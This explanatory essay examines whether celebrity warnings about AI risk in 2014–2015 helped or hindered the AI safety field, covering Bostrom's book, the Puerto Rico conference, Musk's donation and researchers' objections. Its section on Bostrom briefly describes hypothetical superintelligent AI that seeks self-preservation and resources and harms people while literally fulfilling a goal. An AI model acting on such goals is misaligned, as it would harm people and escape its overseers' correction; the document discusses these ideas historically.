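# Whether celebrity messengers helped or hurt the AI safety cause in 2014–2015

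## The warnings of 2014–2015 and how to judge their effect

In 2014 and 2015, several people famous for work outside artificial intelligence (AI) warned publicly that advanced AI could endanger humanity. The best known were Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX; the physicist Stephen Hawking; Bill Gates, a founder of Microsoft; and Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple. A small group of researchers and advocates had been making similar arguments for more than a decade, but other scientists had paid them little attention.

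AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their makers did not intend. The gravest danger its advocates saw was existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They needed money and the help of machine learning researchers, the scientists who build AI systems that learn from data. People still dispute whether the celebrity messengers made these easier or harder to get.

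### The field in mid-2014

In July 2015 Nate Soares, director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, wrote in *An Astounding Year* that fewer than five people had been working full-time on AI alignment a year earlier. Alignment is the technical problem of getting an advanced AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Soares's count is narrow because it leaves out part-timers and people who worked on forecasting or policy. He was also writing just before a fundraiser, when a low starting point makes a year's growth look better. But MIRI's research team still had only three members that summer, so the figure is believable.

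There were also few organisations. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* gives their dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford followed in 2005, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge opened around 2013, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) began work in 2014. Two technology investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, supplied much of the early money. Until about 2012 the field also had close ties to transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome biological limits, including death. Those ties might well have deterred computer scientists who were concerned about their careers. MIRI dropped "Singularity" from its name in 2013, so the effort to look respectable began before any celebrity spoke about AI risk.

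Not all AI scientists dismissed the danger. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, a World Economic Forum article from December 2014, Luke Muehlhauser, Soares's predecessor at MIRI, described a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists. On average, respondents gave a probability of 8% to an "existential catastrophe" from machines able to do most human jobs, and 40% to an outcome that was good on balance. An 8% chance of catastrophe is not small, yet hardly any AI developers were working to reduce it.

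### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Most of the celebrity messengers had read, or at least recommended, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded FHI, published in the summer of 2014. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review in the journal *Futures*, describes earlier writing on the subject as mainly conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books, and calls Bostrom's treatment clearer and more rigorous than any of it.

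Bostrom's argument runs roughly as follows. Of the possible routes to superintelligence, which include genetic enhancement and the emulation of human brains, he thinks AI the most plausible, because software is easy to copy, edit and enlarge. He then asks how fast such a system would improve, and models the rate as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

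Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human engineers supply the effort. Past a certain point, the system supplies most of it, so each gain in intelligence increases optimisation power and speeds up the next gain. Unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly, a single project could pull far ahead of the others.

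The danger comes from two further claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine need not have humane aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Together they imply that a superintelligence could ruin humanity without malice, while doing what someone asked. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, imagined telling an AI to keep people safe and happy, and the AI sealing them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

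Bostrom thought human-level machine intelligence had a fair chance of arriving by the middle of the century. He did not claim that any of this was close, but he wanted research to start early because the problem might take decades to solve. Brundage also noted doubts about the speed of the process. The economist Robin Hanson argued that innovation is spread over too many places for one project to pull far ahead, and the leading machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that growing complexity might stop machines where it had stopped people. The argument was long, heavily hedged and contested, but most of the public heard only a sentence or two of it, from Musk or Hawking. Khatchadourian (2015) observed in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, that the book sold surprisingly well for a dense work of philosophy and became a *New York Times* best-seller.

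### The warnings in order

- May 2014: Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warned in The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, an op-ed prompted by the film *Transcendence*, that success in creating AI might be the last big event in human history "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".
- 3 August 2014: Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", in a post that Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduced.
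- 24 October 2014: Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", as Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) recorded, and likened building it to summoning a demon, the image that Kedmey (2014) chose for the headline of *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*.
- 2 December 2014: Hawking said in an interview, which the broadcaster wrote up in BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".
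- January 2015: FLI held a closed conference in Puerto Rico for about 80 people, by the count of Conn (2015), in *2015*, FLI's review of its own year; an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial came out of it, and Musk gave FLI $10 million for such research, a gift that Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, reported on 15 January.
- 28 January 2015: Gates wrote in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, which Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) quoted, that he agreed with Musk and did not understand "why some people are not concerned".
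- March 2015: Wozniak told an Australian newspaper that computers would take over from humans, "no question", a remark that Entis (2015) picked up in *The Future of AI Is ‘Scary and Very Bad for People’*.
- 11 December 2015: OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit AI research company, with Musk and the investor Sam Altman as co-chairs and $1 billion in commitments from its funders.

Several of the most quoted lines were answers to questions and do not look like part of a planned campaign. An audience member prompted Musk's remark at MIT, a Reddit user prompted Gates's, and Hawking's interviewer had asked him about the new software he used to speak. The op-ed, the conference and the letter did take planning, and in those the celebrities appeared alongside AI researchers. Hawking and Musk also had ties to AI safety organisations. Hawking sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, and CSER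 (2015) called Musk its adviser when it welcomed his gift. Some of what people credit to celebrity is therefore the result of AI safety organisations recruiting celebrities.

### What would count as help

People in AI safety wanted money for research that universities and companies were not funding. They also wanted machine learning researchers to cooperate, because a method for making AI safe is useless if the people who build AI will not work on it or adopt it. Finally, they wanted attention from the public and politicians, which can eventually lead to public funding and laws.

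A gain on one of these measures could be a loss on another. When Musk spoke of demons, he gave reporters a striking headline, and a wealthy reader might have donated. A machine learning researcher who read the same headline might have taken it as an accusation that her work was reckless, and decided to avoid the people making it. A count of newspaper articles would capture the press coverage but not the researcher's reaction.

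Some of the new attention rested on misunderstandings, which people in the field spent time rebutting. Muehlhauser gave most of his December 2014 article to correcting two mistakes: that the case for concern assumes human-level machines are coming soon, and that the fear is of a machine that "wakes up" and turns on its makers. Brundage complained of op-eds that tried to refute Musk and Gates by listing what AI could not yet do, which doesn't answer an argument about machines that may be decades away. Neither blamed the celebrities for the confusion, and films had been spreading the idea of the malevolent machine since long before 2014.

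These aims can't be measured on a common scale. Whether $10 million justified a good deal of ill feeling among researchers depends on whether one thinks money or researchers' goodwill was scarcer in 2014, and the evidence from the time does not settle that. In the summer of 2015, Soares wrote that MIRI was short of talent, but he also wrote in the same post that it could grow much faster with more funding.

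A single verdict on "the celebrities" would also lump together people who did different things. Hawking lent his name to the op-ed and the letter, and gave interviews. Wozniak signed the letter and gave a quotable interview. Gates recommended Bostrom's book and said he was concerned, though he also told an interviewer that he was not trying to "stop things or slow things down". Musk lent his name too, but he also gave money and helped to found a laboratory, so he is answerable for effects that Hawking's interviews could never have had. One could think that Hawking helped and that Musk, on balance, did not.

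### Testimony, hindsight and measurement

What participants wrote at the time is good evidence of what they noticed and believed before the outcome was known. Two days after Musk's tweet, CSER pointed out in *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014) that news outlets covering the tweet had remarked on how few research centres studied the problem, and had named CSER and FHI. This is direct evidence that a celebrity's remark sent some readers towards the organisations. But participants also had reasons to be cheerful in public. In *The AI Wars*, written for FLI, Conn (2015) said that few AI researchers worried about safety at the start of 2015 and that this "all changed quickly". That account flatters FLI, which had organised the year's main event. Soares also called FLI's conference the turning point, but Muehlhauser was already writing of "small but increasing resources"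 for the subject a month before the conference.

People looking back years later can describe what nobody would have published in 2015, such as private conversations, real motives, and colleagues who changed their minds or quietly left. But they know how things turned out. Anyone who now recalls the launch of OpenAI knows that the company released ChatGPT in 2022 and set off a race among its rivals, and it is hard to keep that from affecting a judgement of whether Musk was a good ally in 2015. Opinions of Musk formed for other reasons can also affect what people remember. A recollection is stronger evidence when it is specific and when it agrees with something written at the time.

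Measurements, such as yearly spending, surveys of researchers or counts of articles and political hearings, are less open to this sort of colouring. They can show how much something changed, but only if there is a reading from before the warnings, and often there isn't one. The survey that Muehlhauser described measured concern among one group of scientists at one moment. Without a later survey that put the same question to a similar group, it cannot show whether concern then rose or fell. Even if a rise were well measured, the measurements alone would not show what caused it.

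### What would have happened anyway

The claim that the celebrity messengers helped compares what happened with what would have happened if they had stayed silent. That second, unobserved outcome is called the counterfactual. Suppose a café serves 100 customers a day, a well-known footballer praises it, and a month later it serves 150. In the same month, a railway station opened around the corner, and the café across the street, which he never mentioned, went from 100 customers a day to 140. The comparison suggests that his praise brought in about 10 of the 50 extra daily customers.

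Several things besides celebrity warnings drew attention to AI safety. Deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI, had begun to beat older methods at recognising images and speech, and that alone would have led more people to ask where the technology was heading. Bostrom's book was coming out regardless, and Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, was warning about the risks under his own name. Soares thought that much of the momentum of 2015 came from early meetings, blogs and years of support from MIRI's donors, and he mentioned Musk and Gates mostly as signs of how far the subject had come.

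To judge the effect of the celebrity warnings, we would need to compare AI safety with a field in the same position that no celebrity ever mentioned, and we have no such field. The timing of events is a poor substitute because so much happened within a few months. Musk tweeted about *Superintelligence* before the book's release in the United States, as Newcomb (2014) noted in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, so no record can exist of how it sold there before he endorsed it.

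Musk's case also has more than one counterfactual. He might have given the money and kept quiet; Tallinn had funded this work for years without becoming its public face. Or he might have issued the same warnings and given nothing. A critic who wishes Musk had never talked about demons is imagining a different alternative from one who wishes he had never helped start a laboratory, and evidence for one complaint may have no bearing on the other.

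## The case that famous names opened doors

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads FLI, recalled in *Life 3.0* (2017) that before celebrities spoke up, persistent people had tried for years to interest AI researchers in safety, with limited success. He gives the fullest account of what changed, and famous people appear at almost every stage of it. An op-ed with Hawking helped to start the public debate. Musk's tweet about Bostrom's book led to a phone call, which led to a research fund. Musk then told his millions of Twitter followers about both the January 2015 open letter and the fund.

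Metz (2018) took a similar view from outside the field in his New York Times article *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*. He wrote that others had warned about AI for years, but few had Musk's standing in the technology industry, and few if any had spent as much time and money on the subject. Executives and scientists might mock Musk, he added, but they seemed to be moving towards his position.

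The argument is that fame brought press coverage, the coverage made the subject respectable enough to discuss, and this respectability helped bring leading researchers together at a meeting in Puerto Rico, where their agreement attracted a large donor. Some of these steps are much better supported than others, and the last one puts the events in the wrong order.

### Fame and coverage

Fame brought coverage. The headline of the May 2014 op-ed named Hawking but not Russell, the one AI researcher behind it. That October, The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* said Hawking's essay had "made waves" in the spring and predicted that Musk's remark would cause twice as much controversy among computer scientists.

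Musk's line about the demon shows how much media attention a famous name could attract. According to Tegmark, Musk said it at the very end of an hour-long discussion of space exploration, yet most of the media reported nothing else. A professor who said the same thing at the symposium would hardly have made the news.

The January 2015 letter was also widely covered. The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 newsletter* (2015) listed 15 outlets that had covered it, including the BBC and the Financial Times, and Tegmark later put the total in the hundreds. Galef's *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (2015) listed eight largely separate outlets that had covered the donation. Many AI researchers had signed the letter, so its coverage did not depend on celebrity alone. But one of the headlines Tegmark quotes, "Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Sign Open Letter in Hopes of Preventing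 Robot Uprising", named no AI researchers.

### Did coverage make the subject respectable?

Allan Dafoe, who helped direct AI governance research at FHI, told Metz in 2018 that people could now talk about the risks of AI without seeming "lost in science fiction". He worked on the subject and had no obvious reason to invent the change. But he did not say what had caused it, and other events may have contributed. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players about a decade earlier than leading researchers had expected. Google employees had protested against a Pentagon contract. Metz also thought that public anger at Facebook had done much to make people consider the unintended consequences of technology. The "risks of AI" in 2018 included faked videos and autonomous weapons, which are easier to discuss soberly than superintelligence. In the same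 article Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called worry about superintelligence a fringe position among AI scientists.

Much of the early coverage drew on science fiction for its headlines, so it could not have freed the subject from that association. Engadget's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet* (2015) referred to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* was similarly alarmist. The articles themselves were more respectful. The Monitor's reporter asked whether it was crazy to compare AI with nuclear war and answered "maybe not", citing a growing list of prominent scientific thinkers. Engadget reported that many researchers had signed a letter asking for safety research. Anyone who read past the headlines would have found some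 reason to take the matter seriously, though much of that reason came from the scientists rather than Musk.

Fame got Musk into meetings that AI safety researchers could not easily have joined. Metz described a dinner on 19 November 2014 at the home of Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who had invited Musk because he thought him an alarmist. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's new AI laboratory, and another of its top researchers also came. The Facebook side spent the meal trying without success to convince Musk that he was wrong, and nothing in Metz's account suggests that he persuaded them either.

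### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI was under way before any of the celebrity warnings. Tegmark and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, began planning it in January 2014, and within weeks Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype, had agreed to fund it with up to $100,000 a year. The op-ed with Hawking was FLI's first project and came out of brainstorming meetings at the Tegmarks' house, so it cannot be the reason FLI was founded.

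FLI spent most of the rest of 2014 preparing a conference. Tegmark wanted to move the conversation "from worrying to working", so that people would stop arguing about how frightened to be and agree on research they could begin at once. The conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme and lists the backers as Tallinn, FLI and CSER.

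The scientific organising committee had eleven members, most of whom built or studied AI for a living. They included Russell; all three founders of DeepMind; Peter Norvig, Google's director of research; and Francesca Rossi, president of the main international AI conference. Two others, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University, had already chaired a panel on AI's long-term future for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's leading scientific society, so at least those two had not needed a celebrity to make the subject acceptable to discuss.

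The guests included Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI; Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error; and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher in deep learning. Economists, lawyers and philosophers also came, as did people who had worried about superintelligence for years, such as Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares. Of the four best-known celebrity messengers, only Musk appears in the group photograph.

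Tegmark recruited many of the AI researchers himself, phoning or Skyping large numbers of them to assemble a critical mass that he hoped would attract the others. Weeks after his August tweet, Musk had agreed to attend, and his name may have helped with some invitations. But the effect Tegmark describes is on FLI's own team, which the news "electrified" into working harder.

Superintelligence was one of several topics on the programme. After a morning of overview talks, the participants spent an afternoon on jobs and economic growth. On Sunday morning they discussed how and when anyone might build human-level AI, and that afternoon they discussed whether machines might rapidly improve themselves, with Bostrom and Musk among the speakers. On Monday they turned to law and ethics. Long breaks left time for small-group discussions on the beach. A machine learning researcher could attend most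 of this without deciding whether she believed in superintelligence.

FLI barred journalists from the meeting and imposed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may not reveal who said what. Tegmark traced this decision to the coverage of Musk at MIT. He wanted people with different opinions to find common ground, and he thought reporters had a commercial interest in finding the most provocative quotation and setting researchers against each other. The organisers welcomed Musk, their most famous messenger, without the publicity that normally followed him.

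In July 2015, Nate Soares wrote for MIRI that he had arrived at the conference ready to answer objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk. Instead he found a "rapidly-formed consensus" that many challenges lay ahead, and a shared wish to work on them. His surprise carries some weight because he knew the field and had still expected an argument. But the attendees had accepted an invitation to discuss keeping AI beneficial, and agreeing that many challenges lie ahead doesn't commit anyone to very much. They also disagreed about timing. In a poll of the AI researchers present, the median guess for human-level AI was 2055, and some guessed that it would take hundreds of years.

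### The open letter and its reception

Most of the work on the letter came before the meeting. In its report on the conference, the Future of Humanity Institute credits Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, an Oxford researcher, with the first drafts of the letter and an attached list of research priorities. FLI volunteers had been collecting research ideas and asking for comments on them. Participants improved the list in San Juan, and almost everyone there signed the letter. Soares wrote that the letter resulted from the consensus, but it would be as fair to say that the organisers arrived with a text they expected people to agree on.

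The 2015 letter was worded to make agreement easy. Tegmark reckoned that its most alarming word was "pitfalls". Even Etzioni, later one of Musk's harshest critics, signed it. Two years later, FLI's Asilomar conference in California produced principles that mentioned catastrophic and existential risks outright, and Tegmark thought there was "no way" the participants in Puerto Rico would have adopted them. The letter therefore shows that many AI researchers would support research on making AI reliable and beneficial, but it is much weaker evidence that they shared the fears of Musk or Hawking.

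Musk tweeted a link to the letter on 11 January, describing the signatories as the world's top AI developers. Thousands of people then signed online. Volunteers in India and Boston worked in shifts to check the names by hand, because pranksters kept signing as "Skynet" or "HAL 9000". Tegmark believed that the letter changed the argument, because critics who had said that people worried about AI did not understand it would now have to say the same of many leading AI researchers. This is probably the best evidence that the cause gained respectability, but here the respectability came from the researchers, whose names Musk helped to circulate.

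The press made the letter sound wilder than it was. Tegmark complained that within a day journalists were calling it "apocalyptic", and some illustrated it with killer robots. His favourite article mocked the others for turning a serious technology into a "carnival sideshow". He acknowledged that many reports were sober, but wrote that the media response was first fairly nuanced and free of killer-robot pictures in July 2015, when FLI named the research teams that would share Musk's money. His memory may be a little generous, since a news story on those grants, which survives as Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* (2015), had a headline much like January's, although the text quoted Tegmark as saying that the *Terminator* scenario "distracts from the real issues".

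### The pledge before the meeting

Musk publicly presented his gift as a response to the researchers. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in the announcement that Siegel relayed on 15 January. He added that he agreed with them and was "today" committing $10 million. Soares likewise wrote that Musk gave the money because he was impressed by how quickly researchers were turning to alignment. FHI described the gift in its report as an outcome of the conference, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that later added to the gift, also wrote that Musk announced it after the conference.

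Tegmark gives a different account in his book. He contacted Musk after the August tweet and spoke to him by phone a few weeks later. Musk agreed on that call to join FLI's scientific advisory board, attend the conference and possibly fund a research programme, which FLI would announce in Puerto Rico. The two met at MIT in October to plan further.

On 27 December, six days before the conference opened, Musk told Tegmark by phone that he did not think a safety programme would work. He feared that it would create a false sense of security, and that reckless researchers would press ahead while paying lip service to it. Tegmark argued for the benefits of making the subject mainstream and getting more AI researchers to work on it. After the call, Musk emailed to offer $5 million over three years, then asked, "Maybe we should make it $10M?"

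Musk told the participants about the gift on the evening of 4 January, but did not give the amount. Tegmark asked everyone to keep the announcement secret until after an upcoming SpaceX rocket launch, because the company did not want other news about Musk to distract from it. When Musk said "today" on 15 January, he had already told the participants about the gift 11 days earlier.

Tegmark's version is more believable than Soares's. Tegmark negotiated the gift himself, he gives dates and quotes the email, and his account contradicts a neater story his own institute had published. Soares heard the announcement in San Juan and would have had no particular reason to know about a phone call the week before.

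The researchers may still have influenced Musk. The documents he approved in December drew on months of their work, and he knew that prominent AI scientists were coming. Even fifteen minutes before the session, his assistant warned that he might still not make the announcement. If the meeting had gone badly, he might have reconsidered. But the agreement reached in Puerto Rico cannot explain why he first got involved.

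This order of events supports the favourable view in a different and perhaps better way. Tegmark phoned Musk because Musk had tweeted. If Musk had read *Superintelligence* and said nothing publicly, FLI might never have approached him. His warning helped the organisers because people looking for money could see from it that a very rich man was worried, and it could have helped in this way even without newspaper coverage.

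### The organisers' reservations

The people who gained most from this attention were wary of it. In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, Tegmark wrote that a "cacophony of ill-informed views" was nearly drowning out the call for a sober research agenda. He listed eight of the loudest, starting with scaremongering, and said that many journalists seemed unable to write about AI without a picture of a robot carrying a gun. Most of the other seven items on his list were reasons for dismissing the danger, such as the claim that human-level AI is impossible.

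In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark explained how such coverage could do damage. People who know each other's opinions only from press quotations tend to think they disagree more than they do. A sceptic who has read about Gates in a tabloid may think Gates expects superintelligence any day now, and so decide he is not worth hearing. This account is plausible and fits what happened to the letter. But Tegmark put nearly all the blame on journalists. He found Musk sincere and inspiring, and FLI depended on Musk's money. He complained that the media had quoted Musk's demon remark out of context, but it would probably have sounded alarming in any context.

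In an interview some time after OpenAI's launch, Bostrom told Carmichael, for the Inverse news article *Why the Artificial Intelligence Community Doesn't Like Elon Musk*, that people first had to see that the problem existed and mattered, so that somebody would fund work on it and talented people would take it up. After that, he thought alarm was "counterproductive" because it could alienate the AI researchers who would eventually have to put any safety techniques into practice. He admired Musk less for "his talking" than for also funding useful research.

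On this view, the value of a warning depends on when it comes. By the middle of January 2015, the problem already had a widely reported letter, a list of research topics and a fund. Gates and Wozniak spoke after that. If Bostrom was right, their warnings could achieve much less than Hawking's op-ed or Musk's first tweet, and they still risked annoying researchers. Bostrom did not say when he thought the useful period had ended, so this judgement about Gates and Wozniak is inferred from his argument.

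Two years after the conference, Sebastian Farquhar reviewed the field's spending in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) and found few projects devoted to outreach. He thought this was largely because every organisation wanted to avoid messages that might "frame the issues unconstructively", though he also thought the gap might be worth filling. He did not mention the celebrities, and organisations could have learned this caution from decades of jokes about killer robots. Still, groups that saw the publicity of 2014 and 2015 as a plain success would probably have tried harder to repeat it.

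FLI kept inviting famous people. The actor Alan Alda had hosted a discussion at its launch event in 2014, and both Musk and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt came to Asilomar in 2017. The organisers evidently thought celebrities were useful as long as FLI could choose the setting.

### The celebrities or the conference?

The evidence points more to the conference as the cause of the change among researchers. Tegmark wrote that many of them began to feel comfortable with the subject once they saw that they had a growing community of peers. He and Soares both had a stake in the meeting's success, but GiveWell, which was researching where philanthropists should give, had less at stake and also treated it as important. Its report *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* describes an early attempt to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments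 about AI risk. The investigators largely paused that work when they learned of the conference, and they attended it. They already knew the arguments but had lacked a sign that computer scientists would take them up.

The conference would also probably have happened without Musk. FLI was already planning it when he tweeted, and Tallinn, FLI and CSER paid for it. The organising committee was already well respected. Russell had been speaking about the risk since 2013, and would presumably have helped to write much the same letter. But without Musk, fewer people would have heard of the letter, and FLI would have had no large fund to pay for projects on its list of research topics. Tegmark had regarded persuading anyone to pay for the research as the "ultimate moonshot triumph".

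Musk met leading AI researchers in two different settings that winter. At Zuckerberg's dinner he argued that AI was dangerous, and nobody seems to have changed their mind. Six weeks later in San Juan, nearly all the participants signed a letter asking for safety research. The groups differed, since Facebook's researchers had come to change Musk's mind and FLI's guests had chosen to attend a conference on the subject. But the researchers in San Juan also had a mild text to sign, a list of technical problems to work on and respected colleagues beside them, and no reporters were present. Most machine learning researchers attended neither event and knew of Musk's views mainly from headlines.

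## The case that they put off machine learning researchers

Critics thought that press coverage of the warnings gave machine learning researchers reasons to keep away from AI safety. The writer Calum Chace took the danger seriously and thought Hawking's comments important, but he complained in *The Hawking Recursion* (2016) that newspapers had been full of pictures of the Terminator for about a year. He wrote that the pictures made sensible researchers cringe, and that some might respond by understating the risks. Others, like senior people at Google, stopped talking about the subject.

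Chace did not name anyone who had gone quiet, and people who go quiet leave little evidence of why. Most of those who objected publicly were senior enough to say what they liked. They and their allies complained that the people giving the warnings tied AI to science fiction, accused researchers of recklessness, put public support and funding at risk, and did not build AI themselves.

### Science fiction

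Less than three weeks after Musk's remark about the demon, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks told everyone to relax in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), an essay published on Robohub. He wrote that the fear was an old one, and that films since *2001: A Space Odyssey* in 1968 had shown computers that decide people can't be trusted to run things and start killing them.

Most of the essay is about what machines could not do. Brooks explained that deep learning could label a picture of a cat but did little to help a machine know what a cat was. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from his former company, could steer around furniture and circle a dirty patch until it was clean, but did not know that people existed. A malevolent AI would need intentions of its own and a deep understanding of human beings, and he thought that would most likely take centuries.

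Brooks's points about malice work well against the machines in films, but they don't apply to Bostrom's superintelligence, which does harm while pursuing a goal that someone gave it. His doubts about timing apply to both kinds of machine. Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, also responded to the film version in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, where he said he saw no path for the software his field wrote "to turn evil". Musk's talk of demons invited replies of this kind.

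In June 2015 Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind, complained to a London conference that stories about the Terminator had "somehow managed to dominate the entire landscape". Allen reported in *Google Scoffs at Artificial Intelligence Scarmongering* that he also called the celebrities' fears "preposterous". Suleyman had been milder earlier that year, when he and his co-founders wrote in *General Purpose Learning Machines*, an essay for Edge, that everyone should think very seriously about the safety and ethics of AI (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015). They found doomsday images in the media unsurprising because of how Hollywood portrayed the technology. All three had served on the organising committee for the Puerto Rico conference, so a dislike of the imagery did not stop them from helping the cause.

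The celebrities did not choose the pictures that newspapers printed, but Musk shares some of the blame for the imagery. According to Carmichael, he brought up *The Terminator* himself when he explained why he had invested in DeepMind.

### An accusation against researchers

Saying that AI researchers are summoning a demon implies that they are doing something dangerous and foolish. Oren Etzioni took it that way, and told Carmichael that Musk used "literally religious imagery to attack and impugn the field" while investing heavily in it.

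Yoshua Bengio responded more calmly to the same image. When Knight (2016) asked him in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* whether researchers might accidentally "unleash the demon", he replied that nobody had suddenly found a magical recipe. He said machine learning systems improved very slowly, from millions of examples and in very specialised ways, and were nothing like little viruses that program themselves. He blamed journalists and companies for telling a simpler story and did not mention Musk in his answer.

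Eric Horvitz of Microsoft did not share the worry that humanity might lose control of some machines. "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen", he said, adding that he expected people to be very proactive. ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* presented this as a rebuff to Hawking and Musk. Horvitz had chaired the AAAI panel, so he had better grounds than most for saying that his field was thinking ahead.

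Musk did not always portray researchers as careless. He once wrote that the leading AI companies recognised the danger and had "taken great steps to ensure safety", though he doubted that they would succeed. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) checked this with Vicarious, a start-up Musk had invested in so that he could watch its work, and found that it was doing nothing about superintelligence. The magazine's writer concluded that there was no threat to guard against. Someone who shared Musk's fears would have concluded instead that the companies were less careful than he had supposed. Either way, Musk seems to have misjudged what at least one AI company was doing.

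### The fear of another AI winter

In an AI winter, governments and companies cut their spending on AI because it has failed to live up to inflated promises. There had been two, one in the 1970s and another that began in the late 1980s, and several leading researchers of 2015 had started their careers around the second. MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015) called Yann LeCun's first breakthrough, in 1995, a "false dawn". By then he had spent almost a decade on brain-inspired methods that many computer scientists considered a bad idea. Bengio told Knight that AI had been disappointing for so many years that he used to think "artificial stupidity" would be a better name.

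Warnings about superintelligence could threaten funding by frightening people into opposing the research, or by making AI sound more advanced than it was and so setting investors up for another disappointment. Bengio and the DeepMind founders both complained that some people overestimated the field's progress, though neither blamed the celebrities for this.

The second fear motivated the Luddite Award, named after the English workers who attacked powered looms in the 1810s. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gave it each year to what it considered the worst anti-technology ideas. In December, ITIF (2015) nominated "alarmists" who were "touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", and named Musk and Hawking among them. Campaigners for a ban on killer robots were nominated separately. ITIF (2016) announced on 19 January that the alarmists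 had come first of ten nominees, with 27% of a public vote.

ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite. He found it hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI research, including safety research. He objected to inflammatory language such as "summoning the demon", which he believed would scare policymakers and the public and so erode support for research.

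The vote is very weak evidence of what researchers thought, because anyone could take part. The other candidates included the paper industry and states that had banned red-light cameras. Not every computing professional welcomed the award. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a post on a blog of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists, called the exercise "dumb".

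The award's name was also a poor fit for people who had signed the January letter, which asked for more AI research of a particular kind. Wanting such research does not make someone an opponent of AI. But this objection addresses only the charge of Luddism, which Atkinson had half withdrawn, and not his prediction that frightening language would reduce support for the field, whatever the speakers wanted.

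The prediction that celebrity warnings would endanger AI research funding looked wrong within a few years. Metz reported that by 2018 the Chinese government said it was willing to spend billions on AI, and the Pentagon was aggressively courting technology companies. Researchers in 2015 could not have known this, so some might have resented the celebrities because they believed their grants were at risk, even though the grants were safe.

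### Outsiders

Brooks described the people giving the warnings as "in tech but not AI", and Ng contrasted them with "those of us shipping AI technology". Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, was blunter. Some time after Google bought his company, he told the Times of London that he had rebuked Gates and Musk, and that he did not find it helpful when people who were brilliant in their own fields commented on "something they actually know very little about". International Business Times' *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* relayed the remarks.

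Ng's main argument was about timing. He told Splinter that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Both might become serious problems in hundreds of years, but he could not see how to work on either productively now. He repeated the comparison on the question-and-answer site Quora, in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, applying it to "evil superintelligence" and pointing out that nobody had yet landed on Mars. When the Splinter reporter asked whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years, Ng said that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. The reporter noted that this did not answer the question.

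People who build AI certainly know more than Hawking did about what current systems can do, but it is less clear that they know more about the distant future. Brooks himself cited a report by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala that analysed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' predictions were no different from the non-experts', and both groups tended to expect it within 15 to 25 years. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing. If so, his own estimate of centuries was also a guess, and an outsider's guess about the date deserved no less weight.

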